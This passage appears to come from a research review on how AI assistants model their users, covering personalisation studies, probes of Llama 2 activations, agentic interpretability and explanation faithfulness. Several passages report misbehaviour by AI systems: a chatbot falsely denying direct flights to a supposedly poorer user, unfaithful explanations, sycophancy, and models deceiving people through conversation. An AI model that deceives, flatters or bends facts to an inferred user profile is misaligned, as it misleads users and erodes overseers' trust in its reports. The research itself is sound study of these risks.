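Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, measured test scores as well as opinions. They adapted a company's AI assistant for a data-management product so that it gave novices basic explanations with examples and step-by-step directions, and gave experts short, technical answers. They set each person's level from their job and experience. Sixteen users of the product took two ten-minute tests, each with eight questions from certification exams, using the ordinary assistant for one and the personalised assistant for the other. The scores cover only the questions on which people used the assistant, which left 13 people because three experts answered everything unaided.

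| | Ordinary assistant | Personalised assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (5) | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediate users (4) | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Experts (4) | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| All (13) | 58.1% | 62.0% |

The differences are too small to support a conclusion. Novices, for example, gained at most about three correct answers across the whole group. Participants found the personalised assistant slightly more helpful, but also slightly harder to understand and more mentally demanding. It was also slower and gave novices longer answers.

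Novices reacted differently without a time limit. When four of them later compared pairs of answers to their own questions, they chose the personalised answer as easier to understand 86% of the time. Kass and Finin had noted that economy and familiarity conflict for novices. Here the better balance depended on how much time the novice had, which a model of their expertise does not record.

The pilot also shows how easily a system can misjudge expertise from wording, a weakness that GUMAC's direct statement rule shared. In an earlier set of 1,198 questions to the assistant, experts had written longer questions with more jargon than intermediate users had. During the test, the novices' questions were about twice as long as the experts' and contained the most jargon, and a language model rated them as the most expert. The novices had largely copied the exam questions, against instructions. A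 system that relied on these cues would have given them the short, technical answers meant for experts.

### Personalised research reports

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built MyScholarQA, a system that writes reports on scientific literature using an explicit profile of the user, which the user can read and correct. The system infers this profile from research papers the user selects. The profile covers what the user knows, how they work and write, whom they write for, and what they believe. The system then proposes ways to adapt the report, such as adding a section or skipping basic terms, and the user chooses among them.

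The researchers first tested the system in the usual way, with simulated users and language models as judges, and it did well. The one warning sign was that more of its proposals conflicted with the question when it adapted them to a profile. For one model, 92% of the general proposals were consistent with the question, compared with 82% of the personalised ones.

They then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each while they used the system. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the simulated tests had missed. Some profiles took something that was true of only a few papers and applied it to the person's whole outlook. Others presented a convention of the field, such as listing one's contributions, as a personal trait. The most common fault in the proposals was being so specific that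 the report would leave out useful material. The most common fault in the reports was vagueness.

Four language models then predicted which outputs the participants had liked, and none did better than always giving the more common answer. This matters for the rest of the research because language models are much cheaper than human participants. Balepur and colleagues found that only two of 31 papers on personalisation from a leading 2025 conference included studies with real end users.

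The 73% has no baseline, because participants in the main study did not rate an unpersonalised report. In a preliminary study, all five people preferred the personalised report but liked general and personalised proposals about equally. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what goes wrong with a user model than of how much it helps.

### User models inside language models

An ordinary chatbot may adapt to its user even if nobody has asked it to or given it a profile. Its user model is then whatever the language model has inferred from the conversation. This user model is not implicit in Kass and Finin's sense, because it differs from one user to the next, but it is not explicit either, because neither the user nor the designer can simply look it up.

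Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tried to read this information from the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. In the model they studied, a version of Llama 2, the list has 5,120 numbers. The researchers trained simple classifiers called probes, which multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability:

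> *p* = *σ*(*w* · *x*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers, *w* is the list of weights, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. They trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on thousands of conversations in which language models played users of each kind. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

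The researchers changed this activity to test whether it affects what the chatbot writes. They added a multiple of a probe's weights to the numbers in ten of the layers and asked questions whose answers might depend on the user. Another language model could then tell which answer belonged to which kind of user at least 93% of the time. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers moved the activity towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

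They also built a dashboard that showed the four estimates during a conversation and let users change them. Nineteen people tried it, most of them highly educated and with a background in science or technology. For age, gender and education, the estimates were right 78% of the time after six turns. Over the whole conversation, they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One participant found that answers became much shorter after a change to the education or status setting. Several people disliked seeing the estimates, but most wanted the dashboard and its controls.

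Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, showed that the probes' accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. A simple classifier trained on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without a language model, did about as well as the probes.

| | Chance | Wording alone | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender (two groups) | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| Education (three groups) | 33% | 97% | 96% |
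| Socioeconomic status (three groups) | 33% | 96% | 97% |

The simulated users' vocabulary evidently revealed who they were, so a probe could succeed by detecting traces of particular words. Llama 2 may still have a user model. The experiments that changed its answers are separate evidence that it does, although adding a "female" direction might work partly by making words associated with women more likely.

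Real conversations contain fewer obvious clues about the user. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested whether a language model could guess users' education from their conversations. The model did no better than chance, scoring 33.0 against 33.3 for random guesses.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked for what a model assumes about a user, whether or not it is true. Their method, which they applied to three small open models, has four steps:

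1. Show the model a conversation, ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, and record the probability it gives each answer.
2. Compress the model's internal activity after the conversation into 128 numbers.
3. Add those numbers, suitably converted, to the activity of a second copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation.
4. Adjust the compression and conversion until the second copy gives nearly the same answers as the first.

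The 128 numbers must then encode most of what the model assumes about the user, and researchers can edit them. In one of the models, editing an attribute this way changed answers about that attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for a similar edit to the original activity. The edits also changed what the model assumed about the user's intentions, which could determine whether it refused the same harmful request.

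However, the attributes in the user model are entangled, and editing one also changed 37% of the answers about others. Stereotypes also bundle assumptions, but GRUNDY's designer could list them and correct them one at a time. Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on explicit statements about users scored about 0.98 out of 1 on similar statements but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, so good results on users who describe themselves may not carry over to those who don't.

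These studies have concentrated on user attributes that are of limited use for explanation. Of the four attributes on Chen and colleagues' dashboard, education is the closest to what Kass and Finin cared about, but a system cannot tell from a user's education whether they know what tetracycline does to teeth.

### Agentic interpretability

Research on reading a model's internal activity belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained models work. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, proposed that the language model should help. They define a method as agentic interpretability if a language model actively helps a person understand it over several turns of conversation, by building and using a mental model of that person. This should let the person build a better mental model of the language model in return. The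 definition has three components:

- **Proactive assistance:** the language model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore, without waiting for the right question.
- **Multi-turn interaction:** understanding develops through a longer dialogue, with room for corrections.
- **Mutual mental model:** the language model keeps track of what the person knows and may have misunderstood, while the person learns how the model behaves.

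One imagined example concerns chess, where programs have found ideas unknown to the best human players. A language model could infer from conversation that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and then choose puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone.

Kim and colleagues argue that a system needs a user model by considering one that tries to explain well but knows nothing about the person. It might be able to explain simple concepts by using a lot of computation to produce an explanation that happens to fit. For complex concepts, it has to guess what the person doesn't know or include everything, so it depends on "luck or verbosity". A person who had never studied string theory and only wanted to be able to chat about it would also have to keep telling the system so.

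This is close to Kass and Finin's argument, and part of it can be answered the same way, since people can ask for what is missing. The complaint about repetition is fair, but a system can avoid repetition just by remembering what the user has said. Kim and colleagues count this as an implicit mental model, a definition so broad that even Sparck Jones's rule that "the user is his inputs" would nearly satisfy it. Their stronger requirement, that the system should infer confusion the person has not expressed, needs evidence, but they offer hypothetical examples and no experiment.

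They reply to several objections, including that a deceptive model could use the conversation to mislead. They accept that agentic interpretability may then be the wrong tool, and prefer direct inspection of a model's internals where the stakes are high. They wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, so there was time to learn from cooperative ones. They also suggest questioning a model while changing its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see. This is plausible, but they have not tried it, and it would require researchers to interpret the activity correctly.

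Another objection is that these conversations are hard to evaluate. The person's replies are part of the method, so no two conversations are the same and it is hard to isolate what made one succeed. Kim and colleagues propose measuring the results instead, such as whether the person can afterwards predict what the model will do with a new input or improve its behaviour, or whether the chess player's rating goes up. They also suggest using language models in place of people during development, because human studies are slow and expensive. However, language models failed to predict what Balepur's participants liked, which is a reason to be careful about this substitution.

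*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) repeats the concern about reproducibility and adds that a language model's fluent explanation may not reflect the computation that produced its output. Kim and colleagues also recognise this limitation, writing that models have little understanding of why they sometimes do well and sometimes badly. They hope that a person and a model could work out the reasons together.

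*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that bases its explanations of a model on measurements rather than on the model's account of itself. A user asks a question in English, such as whether the model shows gender bias, and the system picks a suitable tool, runs it on the model, and puts the results into words. KnowThyself holds a conversation but has no component that models the user, so it meets only part of Kim and colleagues' definition.

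### Persuasion and faithfulness

Unlike MYCIN, a chatbot writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reports the reasoning that produced the answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answers to related questions. On average it does, but about 7% of the explanations from leading models, and about 15% from two small ones, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it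 chose to swerve, again killing the men, so the stated principle could not have been the whole reason.

An explanation like that is easy to follow and would suit many readers, so suitability and faithfulness need separate tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, among the causes of coherent but misleading explanations. A good user model could make this worse, because a language model that has inferred which premises a person accepts can build an argument on them, the kind of persuasion Kass and Finin had thought impractical.

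*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones or no explanation. It also cites tests of ways to prevent over-reliance on AI, in which disclaimers that stayed on the screen tended to help people rely on the output appropriately, while some other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions. These results do not show how much a user model increases the risk of misleading people. Measuring that would require an experiment comparing how often tailored and fixed explanations lead people to accept wrong advice.

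Tailoring can also make an answer false without any attempt to persuade. The chatbot that denied there were direct flights to Hawaii had adjusted its answer to a supposedly poorer traveller. It could have accurately told the same traveller that direct flights existed but cost more.

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the writing of the explanation. PEA kept the two apart, but it could draw on the expert system's record of its reasoning. A language model has no such record, so designers cannot copy the method directly. They can settle the factual content of an answer before tailoring it, then compare the versions that different readers would get. Versions for a novice and an expert may differ in length, vocabulary and emphasis, but they should agree on the facts, such as whether there is a direct flight.
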